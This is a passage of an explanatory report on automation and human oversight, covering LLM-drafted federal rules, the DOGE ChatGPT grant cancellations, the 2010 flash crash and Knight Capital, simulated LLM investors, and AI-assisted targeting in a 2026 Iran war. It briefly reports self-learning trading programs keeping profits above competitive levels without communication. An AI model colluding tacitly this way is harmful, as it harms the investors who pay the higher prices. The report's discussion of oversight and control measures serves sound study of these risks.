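The largest gains come from leaving the models' drafts unchecked. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, recommends that agencies use the models only as much as their staff can review, and avoid tasks in the last row altogether. A lawyer can quickly check whether a draft describes one court ruling correctly, but checking that it fits every relevant ruling takes about as long as doing the research from scratch. Omissions in general are hard to catch for the same reason. A reader can look up a false citation, but nothing on the page points to an alternative that the draft never considered. The department lost the airbag case because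 of such an omission.

DOGE allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposed repeal. For 100,000 repeals, that is 20,000 hours, or a year's work for about ten officials. At a normal reading speed, a person can read about 3,000 words in 12 minutes, with no time left to look anything up.

It allowed 0.01 seconds for each public comment. At that rate, staff would have spent just under two hours on all 700,000 comments on the air-quality limit, enough time to read 58 of them for two minutes each. The figure is more plausible than it looks if most comments are copies of a campaign group's letter, because software can group identical letters reliably. But one comment from an engineer who has found a flaw may matter more than half a million of those letters. An agency could test its tool on past rules, where staff have already identified the important comments, and count how many the tool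 misses.

White House reviewers, commenters and courts might catch what the agency's staff miss, but a large increase in rules would strain them too. White House reviewers look mainly at costs, benefits and the president's priorities, so they could easily miss an engineering error, and they work for the same president who wants the rules faster. Among commenters, trade associations employ people to read proposals, but a town beside a freight line usually doesn't, so it would lose track first if the department published five times as many.

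Courts review only the rules that someone has the money and legal standing to challenge, often years later. Caputo notes that judges also tend to ask whether an agency's decision was plausible rather than correct. Language models are very good at writing plausible text, so judicial review is a weak check on their most likely kind of error, which is text that is plausible but wrong.

### Whether the law requires a person to think

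Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency breaks the law if it merely approves a model's draft. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the relevant material before acting, and courts have long required them to explain and defend the mathematical models they rely on. By the same reasoning, an agency would have to explain how it prompted a language model, how it checked the results and why it trusts them.

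Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect the law to have less effect. They think a court is unlikely to ask how an agency wrote a final rule if the rule weighs the evidence, answers the main comments and includes a coherent explanation. They add that the human process already falls well short of the ideal. Agencies largely settle a rule before they invite comments and often hire contractors to summarise the comments, and many commenters write mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit.

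Jones and Ünel are probably right about what courts will do. Judges normally look only at the record the agency compiled, and they presume that officials did their jobs properly. Without evidence to the contrary, a judge has little reason to ask whether anyone read the draft.

A lawsuit did uncover such evidence in one recent case. In 2025 two DOGE employees pasted descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience. DOGE adopted the answers wholesale and cancelled more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 a federal court ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. The government had tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, but according to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government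 by AI* (Ascher, 2026), the court held that they were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and used the results.

The case makes it hard for an agency to blame the software for a bad rule, but it concerned grants and constitutional rights, so it doesn't settle how closely officials must check a draft. It also shows how useful prompts are as evidence, since the question DOGE typed revealed its motive more clearly than any official letter would have.

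Agencies could publish this material. The department's procedures already require a proposal to identify all the material "models" and other information behind it. The drafters probably had engineering and economic models in mind, but a commenter could argue that the requirement also covers Gemini if Gemini influenced the choice of policy. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue in their Notice & Comment article that agencies should negotiate for details of how the models were trained, which agencies usually can't demand when they buy standard commercial software. Those details would help a court less than the prompts, the first draft and a list of what staff changed, because a judge can compare two drafts but can't work out from a vast collection of training texts why a model produced one valve standard rather than another.

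### Could AI make agencies easier to oversee?

Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, thinks capable AI could make government both more effective and easier to hold to account. His argument starts from what he calls the "capability-accountability trap". Governing railways, drugs or air pollution takes experts, but judges, members of Congress and the public can't easily follow their work. Since 1887, when Congress created the first modern regulatory agency, the law has dealt with this by making agencies keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Each requirement made individual decisions easier to review, but together they led to 200-page preambles to regulations that few people can read.

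In his view, the Supreme Court is now trying to make government understandable by making it simpler. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), it ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. The public then knows whom to blame, but the agencies lose expertise and independence.

AI could offer another way out by making complicated decisions cheaper to understand. A judge's clerk could ask a model which assumptions a cost estimate depends on, and a town council could ask what a rail rule means for its crossing. Caputo proposes three changes in the law to go with this:

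- Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- An update that in effect changes the rule a system applies would need the same public process as changing the rule.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards, instead of deferring to their expertise as such.

The file would be worth having even if the rest of the argument failed, because it would close part of Dooling's information gap. Deference to audits is riskier, because an audit can show that a tool summarises comments well on average even when the tool missed the one comment that mattered for a particular rule. Courts would therefore still need to examine the rule itself.

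Overseers would also need a different model from the agency's, because Gemini may well miss the same gaps again when a clerk asks it to check its own draft. They would need full access to the agency's data too. Caputo himself says that being able to understand a decision is only a precondition for accountability, and a town council that fully understands the rail rule may still be unable to change it.

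### Why institutions listen to people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors start from that last problem and argue that states, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Elections and laws matter too, but they work better when the people who use them can also withhold something that governments or companies need.

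AI weakens this tie if it can do most of the work. Agencies and companies that replace people become faster and cheaper, which puts pressure on others to do the same, even if nobody wants the overall result. People's influence gradually shrinks. The argument doesn't depend on an AI seizing power or a politician planning to. Losing influence in one area also worsens the losses in others, for instance when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape the law.

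Writing a transport rule has needed lawyers, engineers and economists, any of whom could object, delay the work, resign or talk to a journalist. Six of the department's employees, for example, gave interviews for ProPublica's report. If one official and a language model can produce the same rule, fewer people know about it early enough to object.

But dependence on staff has often been poor protection. Government lawyers warned about Robodebt before it began, and the scheme went ahead anyway. Dutch officials applied the childcare rules harshly by hand. Civil servants are also unelected, and the power that lets them slow down a dangerous rule also lets them frustrate a government that voters chose. People would also keep the vote. Norway's large oil income makes its government less dependent on taxing its citizens' work, and the country is still a healthy democracy. Kulveit's side can answer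 that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that even an oil state needs people to run it.

*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) takes a middle position, arguing that AI strengthens whoever controls it. A legislator with a good model can turn a principle into a bill without a lobbyist's help, but party leaders can use the same model to write everyone's bills.

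Caputo and Kulveit disagree mainly about what limits oversight. If the problem is that government is hard to understand, AI should help a great deal. If people lack leverage, however, they may get excellent explanations of decisions they can no longer influence. Both could happen at once, and the loss of influence would be easy to miss because the explanations would keep improving.

Researchers could test Caputo's claim fairly soon. They could plant errors and omissions in the record of a finished rule, give it to court clerks, congressional staff and ordinary citizens, and let half of them use AI. His case would be much stronger if the AI users found more of the errors in the same time, including errors the same model had made.

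Testing Kulveit's claim would take years of data. Researchers could measure how often comments from people without lobbyists change a final rule, and how often objections from an agency's own staff do. If both rates fell most in the agencies that automated most, and stayed low after a change of government, that would support the claim. A recovery after an election would count against it, because it would show that voters still had control. The Transportation Department would be a poor test case because it lost thousands of employees before the Gemini plan became public, so researchers couldn't easily separate the software's effects from those of the cuts.

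## Trading systems that react to one another

On a stock exchange, programs can buy and sell thousands of times before anyone has read the first price. People set a program's instructions and limits, but nobody judges the individual trades, so each one is an automated decision. A federal rule, by contrast, takes months to come into force even if software drafts it in 20 minutes, so people have time to object.

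Automated systems have been reacting to one another in financial markets for longer than in any public office. On 19 October 1987, US shares lost more than a fifth of their value, partly because large funds were following computer models that required more selling as prices fell. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) estimates that machine-learning algorithms now account for 60 to 70% of equity trading in the US and other large markets.

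### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US shares had been falling all day as investors worried about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Selling them protected the company against a further fall in the shares it owned. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) names the company as Waddell & Reed.

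A program placed the orders. Its instructions were to keep its sales at 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). This was a joint report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US shares. The company had needed more than five hours for a sale of this size earlier that year, but this one took about 20 minutes.

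| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders buy many of the contracts and end up holding about 3,300 |
| 2:41–2:44 | They start selling too, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price drops another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers stop E-mini trading for five seconds |
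| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling |
| 2:55 | The E-mini is back at its level from before the crash |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs hold a contract for seconds or minutes and avoid building up large positions. They would buy from the fund company only while they could soon resell to someone else. When other buyers became scarce, the programs repeatedly sold the same contracts to one another.

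This sped up the original sale. The fund company's program responded only to how many contracts changed hands, and it could not distinguish real demand from contracts passing in a circle. High-frequency traders bought and sold nearly 140,000 contracts during the decline. At the program's 9% rate, their trading alone could have led it to offer about 12,600 more contracts to a market that was running out of buyers. By 2:45 the waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

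The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, has a system that pauses trading when waiting orders would push the price beyond a set range. A five-second pause gave some sellers time to stop and some buyers time to return. The price then recovered, even though the fund company's program kept selling for another five minutes.

Individual shares were affected more severely. Many firms' programs had shut themselves off because prices were moving so sharply, and staff were checking whether the data could be right. Each firm was being prudent, but together they took most of the buyers out of the market. Some of the remaining orders were placeholders at absurd prices that nobody had expected to be filled. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. An Apple share sold for almost $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000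 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before.

The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, whereas the firms that shut down their own trading one by one left sellers with nobody to trade with.

### Disputed causes

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation did not persuade everyone in the industry. In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large orders with no intention of carrying them out so that others misjudge supply. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year, but his plea did not establish that his orders had caused the crash.

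Aldrich and colleagues found it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. They examined the E-mini order data by the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade. Sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but at prices far from the current one, and such orders had almost no effect on later prices. The data fitted the official account that a very large, clumsily executed sale in a nervous market caused the crash. The researchers could not rule out that some program had reacted to Sarao's distant orders, because they had no access to the programs.

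They also compared the crash with 9 August 2011, another tense day, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed a similar path that afternoon but never collapsed, so heavy message traffic can't fully explain the crash.

The five-second pause may have been necessary to end the crash but not enough on its own. Aldrich and his co-authors noticed that reports of trades in a big index fund began arriving late just as the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data service began to label these reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell old prices from new ones, though the researchers called this idea preliminary.

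Researchers had a record of the orders but could not settle the cause, because they couldn't rerun the day without one participant. Drum (2010) took little comfort from the official finding that nobody had manipulated the market, because regulators can, at least in theory, go after manipulators, but a large sale is an ordinary event.

### How a fall feeds on itself

The crash contained a feedback loop: falling prices triggered sales, and the sales pushed prices down further. A simple sum shows how much such a loop can add. Suppose bad news lowers a price by 1%, and every 1% fall triggers sales that cause a further fall of k%. The first fall causes a second one of k%, which causes a third of k × k%, and so on:

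total fall in % = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

This holds as long as k is below 1. If k is 1 or more, each fall is at least as large as the one before, and nothing in the model stops the price from falling.

| k | Total fall | Fall if trading stops after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.9% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 4.1% |
| 0.95 | 20% | 4.5% |
| 1 | No limit | 5% |

A small change in k affects the total fall far more when k is already high. The total fall doubles if a few more funds adopt the same selling rule and k rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and it halves if a pension fund starts buying as prices drop and k falls from 0.9 to 0.8. So a market can look calm for years while its participants trade in increasingly similar ways, and then fall much further than past experience suggests.

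Speed determines how long anyone has to step in, although it doesn't appear in the formula. This is the gap between computation and control that Sandberg described. Regulators have a working week before the fifth step if each step takes a day, but if each takes a second, only another machine can act in time.

In real markets, k changes as prices fall, because lower prices attract buyers. The sum also does not cover the recovery, which took ten minutes in 2010.

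### Circuit breakers

Five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved a circuit breaker that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Under separate market-wide limits, US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7% below the previous day's close, do so again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

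Markets are unusually well suited to this kind of pause. An exchange matches buyers and sellers on its own computers, so it can stop all of them at once. Prices show within seconds that something is wrong, even if nobody knows what. A saver who can't sell for five minutes still owns the shares. The biggest advantage is that a pause tends to bring in the missing buyers, because they can profit from a mistaken price.

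A badly designed brake can still make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. Investors who feared getting trapped had reason to sell before the limit, which raises k in the sum. On 7 January the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities dropped the system that night. The two limits were probably too close together, because investors had very little time to sell between the first pause and the close.

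A benefits office has no price that moves sharply when its decisions go wrong, but it could count its decisions and stop if the number jumps. The increase in income checks under Robodebt would have triggered any such limit. But officials wanted that increase, so they would have raised the limit or switched it off. Stopping would also do more harm than it does on an exchange, because people waiting for a payment may need it to pay their rent. And no outsider profits from correcting a wrongly refused benefit, whereas a trader can profit by buying a share that has fallen too far.

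Two armies at war have no equivalent of an exchange, which can halt trading for everyone and cancel some trades afterwards. An army that pauses its own systems can't make the enemy pause too, and nobody can undo a strike.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Circuit breakers react to prices, so they offer little protection to a firm whose own software is causing it heavy losses. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, about $10 million a minute.

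The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

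In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. When customer orders arrived with that setting switched on, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders without detecting that the customers already had their shares. From 212 small orders, it produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

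Knight's staff had several chances to stop it:

- From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account as soon as trading began. That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where these came from.
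- The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no automatic alarm, and lagged behind when trading was heavy.
- Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started doing the same thing as the eighth.

By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit. A market-wide circuit breaker would probably not have helped, because Knight was buying 80 stocks and selling 74 others in similar amounts, and much of the effect on an index would have cancelled out.

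People were watching throughout and noticed the problem almost at once, but they had no quick way to find the cause and no permission to shut the system down until they had found it. A simple automatic rule could have stopped the router when it bought more shares than customers had ordered, without anyone having to find the cause or get permission.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that fault but never considered more broadly how it would stop a runaway program. The SEC criticised this habit of preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred.

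### Thirty simulated investors

The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed instructions that people had written. Newer ones learn from experience or reason in words. *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues that the European Central Bank published in May 2026, tested how these newer programs behave when each one's best choice depends on what the others do.

Their setting was an investment fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom had to choose between taking their money out now and staying. Leaving paid 1 for certain. Staying could pay more, but to hand 1 to each investor who left, the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25, and those who stayed bore the loss:

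payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

Here θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1, and W is the number of investors who leave. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves, 1 if 20 leave, and 0.79 if all 29 others leave, so an investor does better to stay only if fewer than 20 others leave. Leaving is better below θ = 0.5 and staying is better above about 0.77, whatever the others do.

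In one set of experiments, each investor was a Q-learning algorithm, which estimates what each choice earns, updates the estimate after every result, and usually picks the choice with the higher estimate. The algorithms trained for 500,000 rounds. In the other set, each investor was a separate copy of DeepSeek's language model R1-0528, released in May 2025, which read a description of the situation and decided once. The researchers repeated the Q-learning experiment 25 times and the language-model experiment three times.

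They also tried a riskier fund, which paid double with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The average return was the same, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before.

| Strength of the fund | Q-learning, safe fund | Q-learning, risky fund | Language model, either fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | All leave | All leave | All leave |
| 0.5 to 0.77 | All leave up to about 0.56, then all stay | Nearly all leave | Some leave, some stay |
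| Above 0.77 | All stay | Most leave up to about 0.85 | All stay |

With the risky fund, the Q-learning investors withdrew from a healthy investment. At θ = 0.8, each received 1 by withdrawing, although staying would have earned each of them an average of 1.60 if all had stayed and 1.05 if everyone else had left.

The cause is the way the algorithm learns from losses. Each time the fund paid nothing, the algorithm cut its estimate of the payoff from staying by 10%. Starting from 1.60, five losses in a row reduce the estimate to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from leaving. At θ = 0.8, any particular run of five rounds has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being all losses, but training is so long that this will almost certainly happen. The algorithm then leaves, and it can correct its estimate only by staying again. It did so at random and less and less often, until by the end it made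 fewer than one choice in a hundred at random. Every investor who left also reduced what the others earned by staying.

Unlucky returns did not mislead the language models, because they calculated the average return instead of learning it from experience. They had trouble in the middle range of θ. At θ = 0.55, some copies predicted that the rest would stay, so they stayed too. Other copies left, either because they predicted a run or to avoid the worst case. All the copies had identical instructions, and they calculated almost exactly how many departures would make leaving worthwhile. They split because staying and leaving were both reasonable, and the instructions favoured neither.

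When the researchers gave each copy its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, the copies no longer disagreed about how to reason. All 30 assumed that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some cut-off, and each followed the same kind of rule. At θ = 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed, which is close to what theory predicts.

The Q-learning result is more a warning about one flaw than a forecast. Q-learning is among the simplest learning methods, and a firm could keep its programs experimenting, though that costs money. The runs were also much milder when the risky fund still paid 0.75 in a bad year. The language-model result comes from one model making one decision, and it depended on the wording, since fewer copies left when the instructions didn't mention a fund. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports less reassuring results from groups of language models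 in simulated bank runs, loan renewals and crowdfunding. Each choice changed the conditions for the rest, and these groups could become fragile too.

### The Bank of England's warning

On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference of central bankers in Portugal that AI agents could make a crisis worse if they respond to the same trigger in similar ways. Similar agents raise k in the sum. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, had similarly concluded from theory that systems that draw on the same data and act very quickly can make the move from calm to crisis more abrupt.

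Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for low-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. As possible safeguards, she said authorities could check whether markets are resilient enough for AI agents, build public policy goals into the agents' objectives, or add guardrails similar to circuit breakers and kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does.

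The Bank of England had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, interpreted Breeden's speech as a possible change of course. In April, the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was testing for herding by AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

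The case against heavy new rules is that automation usually serves investors well. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) says that firms adopt these agents because they trade faster and more cheaply than people. Even in its order against Knight, the SEC acknowledged that automated trading had made trading faster and lowered some costs. Savers pay the gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell a share. If competing programs narrow that gap by two cents, a pension fund that buys 10 million shares a year and later sells them saves $200,000.

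Lower trading costs are a strong argument for these programs under ordinary conditions, which hold on most days. Even on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, most investors who did nothing lost very little. But the programs that make trading cheap can stop trading when they are needed most, as they did that day, so average costs are a poor guide to what happens in a crisis. The programs may not always make trading cheaper, either. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in a simulated market that self-learning trading programs could keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, which made prices less informative.

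On balance, markets seem better off with automated trading and good safeguards, such as trading pauses, than without the automation. These safeguards may need to change for language models, though. A five-second pause in 2010 gave trading programs enough time to reset, but a model that reasons for a minute before each trade would not finish before trading resumed.

Knowing in advance how alike the agents are would help. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to find out which design features lead agents to herd. *Ex Machina* suggests that the maker's name is a poor guide to how similarly agents will behave, since 30 copies of one model disagreed in one situation and reasoned identically in another. Supervisors could present different firms' agents with the same simulated shock and count how many sell.

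Building public goals into the agents would be harder. An agent designed to keep buying in a crash could lose a lot of money while its rivals sold, so no firm would want to be the only one using such an agent.

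## AI-assisted target selection in the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officers used the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software from Palantir, to help choose them. One of that day's strikes destroyed a girls' school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

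Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said people always make the final decision on what to strike and when, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Maven is therefore officially a decision-support system, unlike the trading programs. The military hasn't published how long its staff spend on each approval.

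### What Maven does

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the resulting system, which gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data and written reports on one map. Image-recognition models mark objects that may be military, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. The software can also list possible targets, rank them and suggest which forces could strike them. A language model, which was Anthropic's Claude at the start of the war, helps users search documents and look for patterns.

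Analysts still have to establish what a site is, lawyers advise on whether attacking it would be legal, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can also influence these judgements. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, includes estimating civilian harm among the tasks that AI-enabled tools assist with or perform, so the estimate a lawyer considers may have come from software.

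### The pace of the campaign

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports the White House's count for the first 38 days of the war. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, gives the military's count for the first four days. Other widely repeated figures come from researchers or from Palantir itself.

| Figure | Who gives it |
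|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | CSIS and many press reports |
| More than 2,000 targets in the first four days | The US military |
| More than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days | The White House |
| Ten times the pace that was possible before Maven | CSIS |
| Twice as many Maven users every six months, for over two years | Palantir |

The official total implies an average of roughly 320 targets a day after the first day. UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* reports that defense officials said they had used Maven to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. That matches the military's total for the period, so Maven seems to have played some part in nearly every early strike.

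CSIS doesn't explain how it arrived at a tenfold increase. Figures that Airwars collected suggest a smaller but still large increase. The 1991 Gulf War opened with strikes on 150 separate targets, and before October 2023 air forces rarely declared more than 250 in a day. Israel declared 1,600 in one day in Lebanon in September 2024. The pace also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in position and how hard a government wants to hit, so Maven can't account for the whole increase.

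### How long each target could get

The review-capacity calculation used for benefit claims also applies to targets. The table shows the time available to check each target, assuming 1,000 targets and ten hours of checking per reviewer per day.

| Reviewers | If they check everything on the day | If they spread the work over 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 2 hours |
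| 20 | 12 minutes | 4 hours |
| 100 | 1 hour | 20 hours |

A team of 20 is a realistic size. In a series of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. At the later pace of 320 targets a day, 20 reviewers would have had about 38 minutes for each target. But the time per target has to be calculated separately for each check. If one commander had to approve all 1,000 targets in a single day, he would have had 36 seconds for each, however many analysts had already worked on them.

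The right-hand column may be closer to what happened on the first day, because the US chose when to attack and could prepare in advance. Outsiders don't know how many targets officers had prepared before the war, how many people reviewed them or how long the reviews took.

The most detailed account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based largely on unnamed officials. The officials said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. With Maven, staff could prepare lists of proposed targets in several minutes instead of hours. That figure covers drawing up the lists, including how targets fit the operation's aims, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent verifying a particular site.

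### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images indicate that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* reports that online maps labelled the building as a school and that it had its own website.

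Bloomberg reported that two US Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, and counted at least 123 children among the dead. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 156 dead, including 120 children. Iran has put the total at 168 or more.

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections.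 The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and Lamerd, where the second strike killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the school as a target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

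Accounts of the Pentagon's own findings come from leaks. The preliminary inquiry in March blamed outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the site as military. Bloomberg later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting.

No published official finding establishes that AI contributed to the strike. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, officials involved in the investigation had told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI. Staff had entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear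 why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

If the leaks are accurate, Maven passed on a mistake that people had made years earlier. Staff reportedly erred by treating the absence of a warning as reassurance, when the software may never have checked for the problem. Nothing made public suggests that an image-recognition model mistook the school for a base, or that Claude proposed the school as a target.

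### Could faster targeting protect civilians?

Supporters of Maven argue that it leaves staff more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software let them spend half their time on analysis, they could study each target for about 17 times as long as before. If commanders also asked for ten times as many targets, analysts could study each one for only about 1.7 times as long as before.

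In Iran, the Pentagon used the saved labour largely to strike more targets. It had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90%, according to Bloomberg's sources, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. With 20 days to check 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent two hours on each, and one person 12 minutes. Commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning, and nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

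Earlier experience offers little support for the case for speed. Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of military AI in Somalia in *Maven's dawn* and found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The increase doesn't prove that the software was at fault, because the number or location of strikes may also have changed. But the claim that AI makes targeting safer requires some evidence that civilian harm fell.

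Faster strikes would also save lives on both sides if they shortened a war. The US struck its 13,000 targets in little more than a month, but Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November. By July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

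The best evidence for the supporters' view emerged after the disaster. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said these functions have already caught some anomalies. Software can also quickly compare thousands of sites on target lists with public maps, which might well have caught the Minab error. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

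### Does approval become a formality?

Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, has warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if people just accept the machine's output. In September, witnesses also warned Congress that human approval may not amount to control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

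Reports from Gaza had already raised this concern. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's air force used to run out of targets of military value when it carried out 100 to 200 attacks a day, until an AI system called Habsora ("the Gospel") let it find new ones much faster. An operator reviewed each target only briefly before the strike, according to the magazine. Israel announced 11,000 targets in the first weeks of the Gaza war, which Airwars calculated as an average of 478 a day. The Israeli military says its systems are merely tools for analysts.

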